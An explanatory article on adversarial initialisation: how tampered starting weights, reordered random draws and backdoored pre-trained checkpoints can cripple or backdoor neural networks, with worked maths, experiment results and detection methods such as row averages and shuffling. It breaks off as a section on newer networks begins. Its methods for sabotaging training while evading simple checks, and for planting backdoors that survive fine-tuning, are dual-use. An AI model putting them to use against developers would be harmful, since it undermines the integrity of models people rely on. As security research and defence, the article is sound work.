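# Adversarial initialisation: attacks through a neural network's starting weights, and how they are detected

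## What initial weights are and who can tamper with them

Adversarial initialisation is an attack on a neural network through the numbers it holds before training starts. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, most of them called weights. Training changes these numbers step by step until the function does some task well, such as telling pictures of cats from pictures of trucks. The initial weights come either from a random number generator or from a network that somebody has already trained, and the person who trains the network usually accepts them without checking. An attacker who chooses the initial weights can make ordinary training on ordinary data produce a result the attacker wants.

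Researchers have published such attacks since at least 2017 and used the name "adversarial initialisation" since 2019. Some attacks leave the victim with a network that performs badly, while others leave one that performs well but contains a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern or change that the attacker knows.

### A network with two layers

Grosse, Trost and colleagues, in *Adversarial Initialization*, write two consecutive layers of a network as

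y = ReLU(B · ReLU(A · x + a) + b).

Here x is the list of input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. A and B are tables of weights, with one row for each neuron. The biases a and b are constants that each neuron adds to its sum. The activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A small example network has two inputs, 1 and 0.5, with two neurons in the first layer, one in the second, and all biases at zero. The first neuron has the weights 0.6 and −0.2, so its sum is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The second neuron has the weights −0.8 and 0.4, so its sum is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, which ReLU turns into zero. If the neuron in the second layer has the weights 0.4 and 0.9, the output is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2.

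Suppose the right answer was 1. The loss measures how wrong the output is. Here it is the squared difference between the output and the right answer, which is 0.64. The gradient is a list of how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, the weight 0.4 becomes 0.48, and the first neuron's weights become 0.664 and −0.168. The output rises to about 0.28 and the loss falls to about 0.52. Stochastic gradient descent repeats this many thousands of times, each time using the average gradient over a small batch of training examples.

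The second neuron did not change. Its output was zero, so small changes to its incoming weights, or to its outgoing weight of 0.9, would not have affected the loss. This is harmless for a single input, because the next input may switch the neuron on. But a neuron that outputs zero on practically all inputs, called a dead neuron, receives no gradient from them, and training cannot repair it.

### Why the start is random, and how random

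If every weight in the example started at 0.3, both neurons in the first layer would compute the same sum and receive the same gradient, so their weights would change in the same way. They would stay identical throughout training, and a layer of a thousand such neurons could do no more than a layer of one. Random initial weights prevent this by making the neurons different from the start.

The size of the initial weights also matters, because a signal passes through many layers on its way to the output and the gradient passes back through the same layers. If each layer multiplies the signal by a factor β, L layers multiply it by β^L. Over many layers, a β slightly above 1 makes the numbers explode, and a β slightly below 1 makes them vanish, which stops learning in the layers furthest from the output.

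He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived a rule that holds the factor at one. They followed the variance of the signal, a measure of its spread, from layer to layer. A neuron with n inputs adds up n products of a weight and an input, so the variance of its sum is n times the variance of the weights times the average squared input. Those inputs have come through a ReLU, which removes the negative half of a symmetric distribution and so halves the average square. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by ½ · n · Var(w), and this equals one when

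Var(w) = 2 / n.

He initialisation draws each weight from a zero-centred Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with this variance, and the original paper also sets the biases to zero. How much the rule matters depends on depth. He and colleagues calculated that in one network with ten convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters over an image), using a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 would make the gradient passed back from the tenth layer to the second about 17,000 times smaller than under their rule.

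An older rule is also in wide use. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, found that a steady forward signal requires a variance of one divided by the number of inputs to a layer, while a steady gradient requires one divided by the number of outputs. As a compromise they proposed

Var(w) = 2 / (n_in + n_out),

and drew the weights from a uniform distribution. Their derivation treats the activation function as roughly linear, which ReLU is not. In the comparison by He and colleagues, a 30-layer ReLU network trained under the newer rule and stalled completely under the older one, though at 22 layers both worked.

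Both rules constrain the spread of the weights but leave their order to chance. A layer that connects the 784 pixels of a small image to 392 neurons has 307,328 weights, and He initialisation gives them a standard deviation of about 0.05. Reordering those weights does not change their mean, variance or histogram. A random draw will almost never produce a harmful order, so people have little reason to check for one. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, a later version of their paper, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) note that users typically do not consider the order at all. Their attack reorders randomly drawn weights so that many neurons die.

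Features of the initial weights can survive long training, and in wide networks they often do. In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) set some initial weights to zero so that the remaining ones formed the letter "a" in the weight table, then trained the network to recognise handwritten symbols. With 512 neurons in each of the two hidden layers (those between input and output), the letter was still plainly visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. With 256 neurons in each, it faded as training became unstable. The mark did not harm the quality of training, so the experiment was not an attack.

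### Downloaded checkpoints are initial weights too

Training can also start from weights that have already been trained, rather than from a random draw. He and colleagues recount that the group behind the VGG image networks first trained a network with eight convolutional layers, then used its weights to start deeper ones. Today many users download a pre-trained checkpoint, a saved set of trained weights, and train it further on their own task, which is called fine-tuning. They may adjust all the weights or replace and retrain only the last few layers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) compares weeks of computation on many graphics processors for training from scratch with a few hours on one for fine-tuning.

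The update rule is the same whether the initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution or downloaded from a website, but a stranger can put far more into the downloaded weights. Random weights should contain no information about any task, whereas a checkpoint is useful because it does, and it can also contain unwanted behaviour. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) showed this for language models with weight poisoning, which alters a checkpoint so that a backdoor remains after the victim fine-tunes it.

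### Who is in a position to supply bad weights

Grosse and colleagues describe an attacker who tampers with the routine in a deep learning library that returns initial weights. Few users inspect this routine. The attacker can replace the library on the victim's computer through a security breach, or publish a tampered precompiled copy for people to download. The attacker doesn't know the victim's task or have access to the data, and sees only what passes through the library's interface, such as layer sizes. Grosse and colleagues imagine a company that wants to hold back a competitor. If the competitor's networks merely perform poorly, its developers may conclude that the problem is harder than they thought, whereas they would suspect the software if the networks failed outright. An attacker could similarly tamper with the random number generator that the routine uses.

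A malicious publisher of a checkpoint doesn't need to break into the victim's system, because the victim downloads the weights voluntarily. Other attackers can tamper with weights that someone else published. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained models, with 39 models on offer. Its index was a wiki page, so an attacker could edit it and point a link at other weights. An attacker could also compromise the server that held the files, or replace a file in transit if it travelled over an unencrypted connection. Checksums, which are short fingerprints of files, should expose a replaced file. For one popular model the published checksum did not match the file, probably because of an innocent update, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 entries had no checksum. The survey covers only one repository,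 but checksums have the same limitation elsewhere. They prove only that a file is the one the publisher listed, and a malicious publisher can list a correct checksum for a backdoored model.

A hired trainer has the widest access. The client sends training data and a description of the network, and receives finished weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm could build in a backdoor and then sell applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change so that the bank approves the loan. Such a trainer can change the data, the settings or the final weights directly. But the paper also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain simple kinds of network the trainer can plant a backdoor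 by tampering only with the random numbers at the start and doing everything else exactly as the client prescribed.

### Spoiling the result or planting a backdoor

The first papers to use the term "adversarial initialisation" studied initial weights that impair training. Grosse and colleagues wanted to lower the accuracy of the victim's network or lengthen its training. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, used the term for weights that they had first trained on randomly assigned labels. Starting from these weights, plain stochastic gradient descent reached networks that did well on the training data but poorly on new data. They did this to study why neural networks normally generalise as well as they do, not to design an attack. Neither paper planted a backdoor, although the term is also used more broadly for any initial weights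 that an attacker chooses, including backdoored checkpoints.

The attacker's aim determines what the victim can notice. The victim can measure a spoiled network's low accuracy, but may not know what accuracy to expect on a new task. A backdoored network has normal accuracy on normal inputs, so the usual test on held-out data won't detect the backdoor. The attacker activates it with a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or a particular word in a sentence. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

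*BadNets* is the classic demonstration, and it used data poisoning, in which the attacker adds manipulated examples to the training set. Gu and colleagues acted as a hired trainer. They copied some images of handwritten digits, added one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, gave the copies false labels and trained a standard network on the mixture. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 99.91% of images with the trigger. They then trained a detector for American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without poisoned data.

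In their last experiment, Gu and colleagues used the poisoned network as another user's initial weights. The user downloads the detector of American signs and retrains it on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network reached 74.9% accuracy on clean images, slightly more than a network retrained from an unpoisoned checkpoint. On images with the trigger it reached only 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones. This was a mild test of whether the backdoor survives retraining, because the user retrained only the last, fully connected layers, and the neurons that respond to the trigger were in the convolutional layers, which were left unchanged.

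The Swedish case also shows how adversarial initialisation differs from data poisoning. The user's own data were clean, so inspecting them could not have revealed the attack. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) distinguishes the two by whether the attacker hands over a poisoned dataset or a model that already contains the backdoor. The attacker may well have used poisoned data to make that model, and in that paper needs the victim's dataset or a similar one to do so. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, conclude from the same distinction that cleaning the dataset is not enough to defend against tampered weights, and that the defender also has to check the weights and where they came from.

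The table sets out the attackers by what they can reach and what they want.

| Attacker | Point of access | Knowledge needed | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a tampered library (Grosse and colleagues) | The routine that returns random initial weights | Sizes of the layers | Low accuracy or slow training |
| Supplier of weights trained on random labels (Liu and colleagues) | The initial weights | The training inputs, without their labels | Poor accuracy on new data |
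| Publisher of a checkpoint (Kurita and colleagues) | The downloaded weights | Limited knowledge of the victim's data and fine-tuning procedure | A backdoor that survives fine-tuning |
| Hired trainer (Gu and colleagues) | The whole training run | The client's training data and network design | A backdoor in the delivered network |
| Hired trainer who alters only the randomness (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The random numbers at the start | The client's training data and prescribed algorithm | A backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can find |

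## 2019: reordering the initial weights to cripple a network

Grosse and colleagues published the first version of their reordering attack in February 2019. *On the Security Relevance of Initial Weights in Deep Neural Networks* (Grosse, Trost and colleagues, 2020) is a shorter version for ICANN, a conference on neural networks, and a long version with further experiments followed in November 2020. In all three versions, the attack works because two consecutive layers can cancel each other if the negative weights are in the right places, and random weights always include enough negative ones.

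### What the attacker may change

In the first version, the victim watches the loss and the mean and variance of the weights during training, and would become suspicious if gradients exploded or vanished. Outright failure would also raise suspicion, so the attacker wants the network to do better than random guessing but perform worse, or take longer to train, than it should.

Someone who controls the victim's software library could cripple a network in cruder ways, and Grosse and colleagues explain why they rejected them. Shrinking or enlarging all the weights disturbs training, but basic statistics expose it. The library could create smaller layers than the victim asked for, but the victim would notice when saving or inspecting the model. Cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.000001 slowed training and lowered accuracy in their tests. However, developers routinely tune the learning rate,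 so they would probably find the fault or undo it by accident. The attacker could also tamper with dropout, a technique that sets randomly chosen neuron outputs to zero during training, but the victim can train without it.

Grosse and colleagues therefore narrowed the attack to the routine that returns the initial weights. The attacker sees the shapes of the weight tables in the order the library creates them, and must keep the mean, variance and shape of the original weights, which reordering does automatically.

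Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) later applied the same trick to dropout in *Dropout Attacks*. They kept the dropout rate the same and changed only which outputs were set to zero. When the largest outputs were always removed, accuracy on two standard ten-class image datasets fell to between 10% and 12%, about as good as guessing. Yuan and colleagues name a network's initialisation as another possible target. Software that audits a training run usually checks whether each operation returns valid values, so it can miss a harmful choice that is still valid.

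### How two reordered layers cancel each other

The attack works on the two-layer structure from the previous section:

y = ReLU(B · ReLU(A · x + a) + b).

The attack assumes that the inputs in x are not negative, which holds for pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. The library first draws A and B in the normal way. The attacker then moves the most negative weights of A into the upper rows and the most positive into the lower rows. Each row holds one neuron's weights. With an even split, the neurons in the upper half have almost only negative weights, so their sums are negative and ReLU turns them into zero. The neurons in the lower half respond strongly to almost every input.

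Each column of B holds the weights that the second layer applies to one neuron of the first. The attacker puts the large weights of B into the first columns, where they multiply zeros, and the small ones into the last columns, where they multiply the outputs of the neurons that still respond. Because these small weights are negative, the second layer outputs zero as well.

A network with two inputs and two neurons in each layer is enough to show this. A below has the same weights as the example network in the previous section.

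| Table | Order | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | As drawn | 0.6, −0.2 | −0.8, 0.4 |
| A | Reordered | −0.8, −0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| B | As drawn | 0.4, −0.5 | −0.3, 0.9 |
| B | Reordered | 0.9, −0.5 | 0.4, −0.3 |

With inputs of 1 and 0.5 and all biases at zero, the first layer as drawn outputs 0.5 and 0, and the second outputs 0.2 and 0. After the reordering, the first layer outputs 0 and 0.8. The sums in the second layer are then −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4 and −0.3 × 0.8 = −0.24, and ReLU turns both into zero. The second layer also outputs only zeros for any other pair of non-negative inputs.

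Training cannot repair the damage, because the dead neurons in the second layer pass no gradient back. The first-layer neurons that still respond therefore never change. Rister and Rubin (2020) studied the same condition without an attacker in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*. They showed that a ReLU layer outputs zero for all non-negative inputs exactly when none of its weights and biases is positive, and that a single dead layer makes the whole network untrainable. The reordered B contains positive weights, but only in columns that multiply zeros, so they have no effect.

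Untampered random weights very rarely cause this in a network of ordinary width. Rister and Rubin considered networks in which every layer has n neurons and each weight is as likely to be negative as positive. With k layers, the probability that such a network starts alive is at least (1 − 2^−n)^k, which is more than 99.98% for ten layers of 16 neurons. For narrow, deep networks, they proposed a remedy that is nearly the reverse of the attack. It uses the training data to choose which weights should have their signs flipped, so that at least a fraction 2^−k of the data points still produces a gradient. Each weight taken alone keeps its usual distribution and, as in the attack, only the relationships between weights change.

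For a table with m rows and n columns, of which the attacker fills a fraction r with small weights, Grosse and colleagues give the probability that chance alone would sort A in this way as

(r·m·n)! · ((1 − r)·m·n)! / (m·n)!.

For the table with four weights above, this probability is one in six. For a layer that connects 784 pixels to 392 neurons, with an even split, it is roughly one in 10^92,500. Grosse and colleagues argue that the tampering is hard to detect because the reordered weights could have arisen by chance. That is true if the victim checks only means and variances, but not if someone checks the order of the weights. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider could blame bad luck for tampered dropout, but a supplier caught with such a weight table could not plausibly do the same.

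### Leaving some neurons alive

An even split in two consecutive layers blocks the network completely, which the victim would notice. Grosse and colleagues therefore devised two weaker versions.

For the soft knockout attack, the attacker chooses a fraction r and separates the smallest fraction r of the weights in each weight table from the rest. The small weights go into the upper rows of odd-numbered tables and the last columns of even-numbered tables. The order within each block stays random. Grosse and colleagues note that the work grows only in proportion to the number of weights, because one pass over a table is enough to split it. If r is well below one half, the blocks no longer line up exactly, so some neurons in the second layer have a chance of responding.

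The shift attack keeps the even split, with the negative weights on one side and all others on the other. It then shifts the columns of B sideways by s positions, wrapping them around at the edge. As a result, the outputs of s of the first-layer neurons that still respond are multiplied by positive weights instead of negative ones. Grosse and colleagues equate s with the number of active neurons, and in their experiments s gave finer control over the final accuracy than r did.

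This outline of the shift attack can't be complete, though. In a network with 392 neurons in the first layer and s = 8, each neuron of the second layer would add up 8 positive contributions and 188 negative ones of about the same size, so it would still output zero and the network would learn nothing. Yet the networks that Grosse and colleagues attacked with s = 8 did learn, if badly. Their pseudocode leaves out how the attack reshapes the tables and what it does with rows and columns that contain both small and large weights. The first version shifts the columns of B, whereas the pseudocode in Grosse's doctoral thesis shifts the rows of A, which by the same arithmetic would not help either. Reproducing the attack would probably require the original code.

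In her thesis, *Why is Machine Learning Security so hard?*, Grosse (2020) describes how the attack developed. She first found a way to deactivate neurons by numerical optimisation, Trost extended this to the soft knockout, and Mosbach later suggested the shift.

The attack also has a version for convolutional layers. Each filter produces one output image, called a channel, and each filter in the next layer has a separate set of weights for every incoming channel. The attacker distributes the smallest weights of the first layer over half of its filters, which leaves half of the channels without a signal. In every filter of the second layer, the attacker assigns the small weights to the channels that still carry a signal and the large weights to those that don't. All output channels will probably be zero. To weaken the attack, the attacker can shift the channels in some filters of the second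 layer and leave the other filters fully blocked. They can adjust both the size of the shift and the number of filters to which it applies.

### The probability that a neuron dies

Grosse and colleagues also calculated how likely a reordered layer is to deactivate a neuron. Suppose the weights of A come from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the attacker splits off the smallest fraction r. Let z be the point below which a fraction r of the standard bell curve lies, and φ(z) the height of the curve at that point. The averages of the small and the large weights are then

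μ_S = −σ · φ(z) / r and μ_L = σ · φ(z) / (1 − r).

The small block always has a negative average and the large block a positive one. The weights within each block also vary less than the full set did. With an even split, the averages are −0.80σ and +0.80σ, and the standard deviation within each block is 0.60σ.

A neuron adds up n products of a weight and an input, plus its bias. If the inputs have mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x, and the neuron's weights have mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, the sum h has

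mean(h) ≈ n · μ_x · μ_A + bias,

variance(h) ≈ n · (μ_A²σ_x² + σ_A²σ_x² + σ_A²μ_x²).

For large n, the central limit theorem implies that h roughly follows a bell curve. The probability that the neuron outputs zero is the share of this curve at or below zero. The derivation assumes that the inputs have similar distributions and are independent of one another and of the weights.

The formulas can be applied to MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. A calculation in *MNIST mean and std*, a forum thread on a programming exercise, gives a mean brightness of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081 over the 60,000 training images. The numbers below are calculated from the formulas using the rounded values 0.13 and 0.31, zero bias and an even split. Grosse and colleagues do not report them.

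- He initialisation gives the weights a standard deviation of √(2/784) ≈ 0.0505.
- The small weights average −0.80 × 0.0505 ≈ −0.040, with a standard deviation of about 0.030.
- The input to a neuron in the upper half of A has a mean of about 784 × 0.13 × (−0.040) ≈ −4.1.
- The standard deviation of that input is about 0.45.

The neuron's mean input is about nine standard deviations below zero, so the chance that it responds to any given image is about 5 in 10^20. With unaltered random weights, the mean would be zero and the chance would be one half.

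The second layer is affected at least as badly. The 196 neurons in the lower half of A each output about 4.1. If B has 392 columns, He initialisation gives its weights a standard deviation of about 0.071, and the negative half of those weights averages about −0.057. Each second-layer neuron therefore receives about 196 × 4.1 × (−0.057) ≈ −46.

Real pixels are not independent. A pen stroke makes neighbouring pixels bright together, and a thick digit contains far more ink than a thin one, so the true spread is wider than 0.45. This hardly matters when the weights are evenly split between negative and positive, because the small weights are then all negative, and negative weights multiplied by non-negative pixels can't add up to a positive number, however the pixels are correlated. A random draw seldom contains exactly as many negative weights as positive ones, but typically at most a few hundred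 of this layer's roughly 154,000 small weights will be positive, all barely above zero.

This is the main reason the attacker doesn't need to know the data. The bias also makes little difference. Grosse and colleagues used a bias of 0.1 in their fully connected networks, which moves the mean from −4.1 to −4.0. That bias could switch a neuron on only if the image's total brightness were less than that of about two and a half fully lit pixels, and the average MNIST image is as bright as about 102.

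The formulas are more useful for comparing layers of different sizes. With an even split and zero bias, they reduce to

mean(h) / standard deviation(h) ≈ −0.80 · √n / √(σ_x²/μ_x² + 0.36).

The standard deviation of the weights cancels out because scaling all the weights scales the mean and the spread of h equally. Having more inputs helps the attacker. The mean grows in proportion to n but the spread only with the square root of n, so a wide layer behaves more predictably than a narrow one. The other quantity, σ_x²/μ_x², describes how unevenly the inputs are distributed. Grosse and colleagues conclude that it has little influence, based on curves for values between 0 and 2 with 16 inputs. MNIST's value is well outside that range, at about 5.7, but the effect of its 784 inputs more than offsets this.

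The assumption that inputs are never negative matters much more. Many developers centre their data by subtracting the mean from every pixel and dividing by the standard deviation. The exercise that prompted the forum thread does this with MNIST, so a black pixel has the value −0.42 and the average pixel is zero. With μ_x = 0 and no bias, the mean of h is also zero, and the formulas give a reordered neuron the same even chance of responding as an ordinary one. The attack on the first two layers then becomes much less effective. It can still work in later layers, where the inputs have passed through a ReLU and so can't be negative, and Grosse and colleagues point out that the two layers can be anywhere in a network. But the networks they tested on MNIST have only three weight tables, which leaves no complete pair after the first. By this reasoning, centring the data would protect a shallow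 network much better than a deep one.

A similar calculation helps to explain why the soft knockout is hard to control. In the networks that Grosse and colleagues trained on MNIST, the first layer has 392 neurons and the second has 49. With r = 0.2, the lower 80% of the first layer still responds. Neurons making up 60% of the layer are matched with large weights in B, which average +0.35σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of B's weights. The remaining 20% are matched with small weights, which average −1.40σ. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 0.35σ − 0.2 × 1.40σ = −0.07σ for each neuron in the layer, compared with −0.40σ for an even split.

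With a pull this weak, about 2% of the second-layer neurons would respond to a typical image, or roughly one in each network. That neuron passes a gradient back, and training can rebuild the network from there. At r = 0.3, the chance that a given neuron responds is below one in ten million. This rough estimate fits the experiments, in which most networks recovered at r = 0.2 and none learned anything when r was above 0.3.

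### Small networks and other activation functions

Reordering works poorly on small networks. Grosse and colleagues also used a data set of credit applications with 14 features and one of emails with 56, and gave the first hidden layer half as many neurons as there were features. The credit network therefore has only 98 weights in its first table. With so few weights drawn, about five of the 49 smallest can easily be positive, and a single positive weight may decide the outcome of a sum of 14 terms.

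For such networks they computed harmful weights directly, by solving

minimise Σ_c Σ_j F_c(X_j), with the norm of each weight table held constant.

F_c(X_j) is the network's output for class c on input X_j, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Minimising the outputs pushes the neurons towards zero, while the fixed norm tends to keep the weights close to their original values. Solving this problem exactly would require the victim's data and the complete network. Grosse and colleagues instead used inputs drawn from a uniform distribution and replaced the later layers with fresh random weights. A standard optimiser from SciPy, a library for scientific computing, solved this version in less than a second. The method gives the attacker little control, since the networks either failed completely or reached their usual accuracy more slowly. It is also easier to detect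 in principle than reordering, because it produces new numbers rather than rearranging the old ones.

Networks with sigmoid activations need a different attack. The sigmoid function always outputs a number above 0 and below 1, so an attacker can't switch a neuron off completely. In the long version of their paper, Grosse and colleagues made the gradients vanish instead. They set almost all the weights in a table to very small values and put large ones in a single line of the table. They then rescaled and shifted the weights to match the mean and variance of the originals. The small weights shrink the gradient at every layer as it passes backward through the network.

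The attack lowered accuracy in sigmoid networks and, in a test on MNIST, in a ReLU network. A check of the weights' mean and variance doesn't detect it, but a histogram would show one tall spike and a few outliers instead of a bell curve.

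## How well the reordering attack worked and how it can be noticed

The shift attack held small image classifiers at about half their usual accuracy on two tasks. The soft knockout mostly either stopped training altogether or delayed it. Both attacks leave an obvious pattern in the order of the initial weights, so they succeed only if nobody checks that order.

### Experiments on three sets of images

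For each setting, Grosse and colleagues trained 50 tampered networks, each from a different seed (the number that starts a random number generator). They compared these with 50 untampered networks that used the same seeds. For each network, they recorded the best test accuracy and the epoch (pass through the training data) in which it occurred.

The experiments used three image datasets with ten classes each, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. These were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of things such as cars, trucks and cats). The networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were fully connected, with 392 and 49 hidden neurons, and trained for 300 epochs. The network for CIFAR-10 was LeNet, a convolutional design from the 1990s, trained for 200 epochs. All networks used He initialisation and Adam, a common variant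 of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

| Images and network | Attack | Usual accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Soft knockout, r = 0.2 | Above 90% | Usual level for most seeds, but later |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Soft knockout, r above 0.3 | Above 90% | No better than guessing |
| MNIST, fully connected | Shift of 4 or 8 | Above 98% | About 50% at best |
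| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Shift of 4 or 8 | Above 90% | About 50% at best |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | Shift of 4 | 65% | Most networks fail |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | Shift of 8 in one filter | 65% | About 43% on average |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | Shift of 8 in 16 filters | 65% | About 50% on average |

The soft knockout gave the attacker little control over fully connected networks. At r = 0.25, between the two values in the table, networks still either failed completely or reached their usual accuracy late. Those that failed typically did best in their first epoch. On the small credit and spam data sets, even r = 0.45 had little effect on accuracy, and some spam networks did better than their untampered counterparts. The damage there was mainly slower training, which took between two and ten times as long across the attacks tested on small data sets.

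The soft knockout harmed LeNet more. With r = 0.2 in every second layer and an even split in the others, its best accuracy stayed below 50%. Accuracy usually peaked near the start of training and then fell, which a developer would probably find odd.

The shift attack came closer to the attacker's goal, because the networks learned something but not enough. On Fashion-MNIST they also needed about 50 more epochs to reach their best accuracy. But several MNIST networks failed outright, and Grosse and colleagues found that 10 active neurons on MNIST and 12 on Fashion-MNIST were enough for normal accuracy. The attacker therefore has to keep the active share of the first layer's 392 neurons within a narrow range, roughly 1% to 3%, without knowing the task.

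CIFAR-10 needs more active neurons than MNIST, so no single setting suits every victim. Grosse and colleagues propose that the attacker estimate the task's difficulty from the network's size and activate a matching fraction of its neurons. They did not test this rule, and developers don't always match a network's size to its task. They also point out that a victim who overcomes the attack by enlarging the network still ends up with a bigger model that takes longer to train.

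### Other training settings and unlucky seeds

A developer whose network performs poorly will usually adjust the training settings first. Grosse and colleagues tried four learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.01 on MNIST with a shift of 4. The best accuracy rose from 40% to 55%, still far below the usual 99%, and higher rates made more networks fail completely. Replacing He initialisation with Glorot's rule made little difference to the attack with a shift of 8, as expected from the calculation in the previous section, where the standard deviation of the weights cancels out.

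There is less evidence on optimisers. Grosse and colleagues compared Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent only on the credit and spam networks, using the attack that computes harmful weights directly. Adam learned faster and reached higher accuracy than gradient descent, both with and without the attack. They argue that no optimiser can do much when the gradient is zero.

Starting again with a new seed doesn't help either, because the tampered routine reorders every draw. A few untampered networks also trained badly, reaching only 60% or 80% accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Grosse and colleagues took this as a hint that stealthier attacks may exist.

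One such attack would be to search for a seed whose weights happen to train badly. These weights would be genuine output of the random number generator, so no check of their distribution would find anything wrong. An attacker who controls only the seed couldn't produce a reordered weight table, since a 64-bit seed allows about 10^19 different draws and the chance of a draw giving such a table is around one in 10^92,500. It is unclear whether a seed that is bad for one task is also bad for another, as it would need to be if the attacker doesn't know the victim's task.

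Initial weights can also make a network easier to fool. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) compares four standard ways of drawing them. The resulting networks had similar accuracy on ordinary MNIST images, but on images with small changes designed to cause errors, the gap between the best and worst methods reached around 60%. A supplier could therefore weaken a network by swapping one standard method for another, without lowering its ordinary test accuracy.

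### Finding and undoing the reordering

The loss curve doesn't reveal the attack. A tampered network trains normally but with fewer working neurons, so its loss falls smoothly and levels off higher than it should. The developer may blame the learning rate or the size of the network. Checking the mean and variance of the weights doesn't reveal the attack either, because reordering leaves both unchanged.

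Plotting a weight table makes the reordering obvious. An untampered table looks like noise throughout, while a reordered one has a dark block and a light block. In a convolutional network, the developer can also check the filters' output images, many of which are blank under the attack. Grosse and colleagues note that shuffling the weights undoes the tampering. This works because the values came from a proper random draw and only their order is wrong. The developer has to shuffle before training, since shuffling afterwards would destroy what the network has learned, and has to use code that the attacker hasn't touched.

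Grosse and colleagues explain that developers rarely inspect whole weight tables, because they expect to see noise and because the tables of large networks take up a lot of storage. But a developer doesn't need to store or plot anything. The average of each row and column is enough, as a calculation for the MNIST network shows:

- In an untampered first layer, the average of a row of 784 weights has a standard deviation of 0.0505 / √784 ≈ 0.0018.
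- An even split moves every row average to about −0.040 or +0.040, which is 22 standard deviations from zero.
- In the second layer, each column has only 49 weights, and the column averages lie about 5.6 standard deviations from zero.

The same check would catch a more careful attacker. The order of the neurons within a layer doesn't matter, so the attacker could scatter the negative rows among the positive ones and rearrange the next table to match. A plot would then show stripes instead of blocks, but the row averages would be just as extreme, because the attacker needs the negative averages to switch the neurons off.

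A developer can also train a network on a well-known data set such as MNIST and compare the accuracy with published results. Grosse and colleagues expect that this could start an arms race, in which the attacker tampers only with networks whose layer sizes don't fit those data sets. Switching to a method such as logistic regression, a network with a single layer, would make the initial weights much less important, but such methods can't replace deep networks in most of their uses.

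### Advice on programming forums

In the first version of the paper, Grosse and colleagues call the defences straightforward and say that developers don't normally take these steps. The conference version leaves out the discussion of plotting and shuffling. There, they instead ask whether anyone would fall for an attack that is so easy to fix, and answer that it depends on whether the victim knows about the attack. To find out what advice a puzzled developer would get, they studied Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange, two question-and-answer sites that programmers use.

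They searched both sites in November 2019 and January 2020 for phrases such as "neural networks low accuracy", read the posts, and sorted the relevant questions by hand according to symptom. Of these questions, 115 described low accuracy on both training and test data, which is the symptom the attack causes. For 32.2% of these 115, somebody suggested looking for a bug, for 31.3% checking or adding data, and for 30.4% changing the model.

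Only four questions, or 3.5%, received advice that could have exposed the attack. In three of them, the network was not learning or its loss was growing out of control, symptoms that a careful attacker avoids causing. In the fourth, the reply recommended checking the gradients on a small batch of data. This check is meant to find errors in the code that computes gradients, and under the attack the gradients are mathematically correct, though a developer might still notice how many of them are zero.

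The study supports the claim that few people suspected the initial weights, but it has weaknesses. Its counts are inconsistent, since 122 of the 332 posts should remain after the stated exclusions, but the categories contain 159. One of the four useful replies contained a good way to find this attack, which is to look for layers whose outputs are all zero or all non-zero. That reply had a rating of 167, so many readers had probably seen it. The study also measured what strangers wrote in short replies, not what a company would do after months of poor results.

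The two versions of the paper are compatible, because the attack is trivial to find and repair once someone suspects it but could have lasted a long time if nobody did. It is still weak in the long term, since a single published warning and a few lines of code remove most of its value.

### Whether the attack would work on newer networks

The fully connected networks had about 327,000 weights, and LeNet was already two decades old when Grosse and colleagues tested it. Current networks contain components that these designs lack, and several of those interfere with the attack. The claims in the following paragraphs are inferred from how the attack works, not from tests of it.

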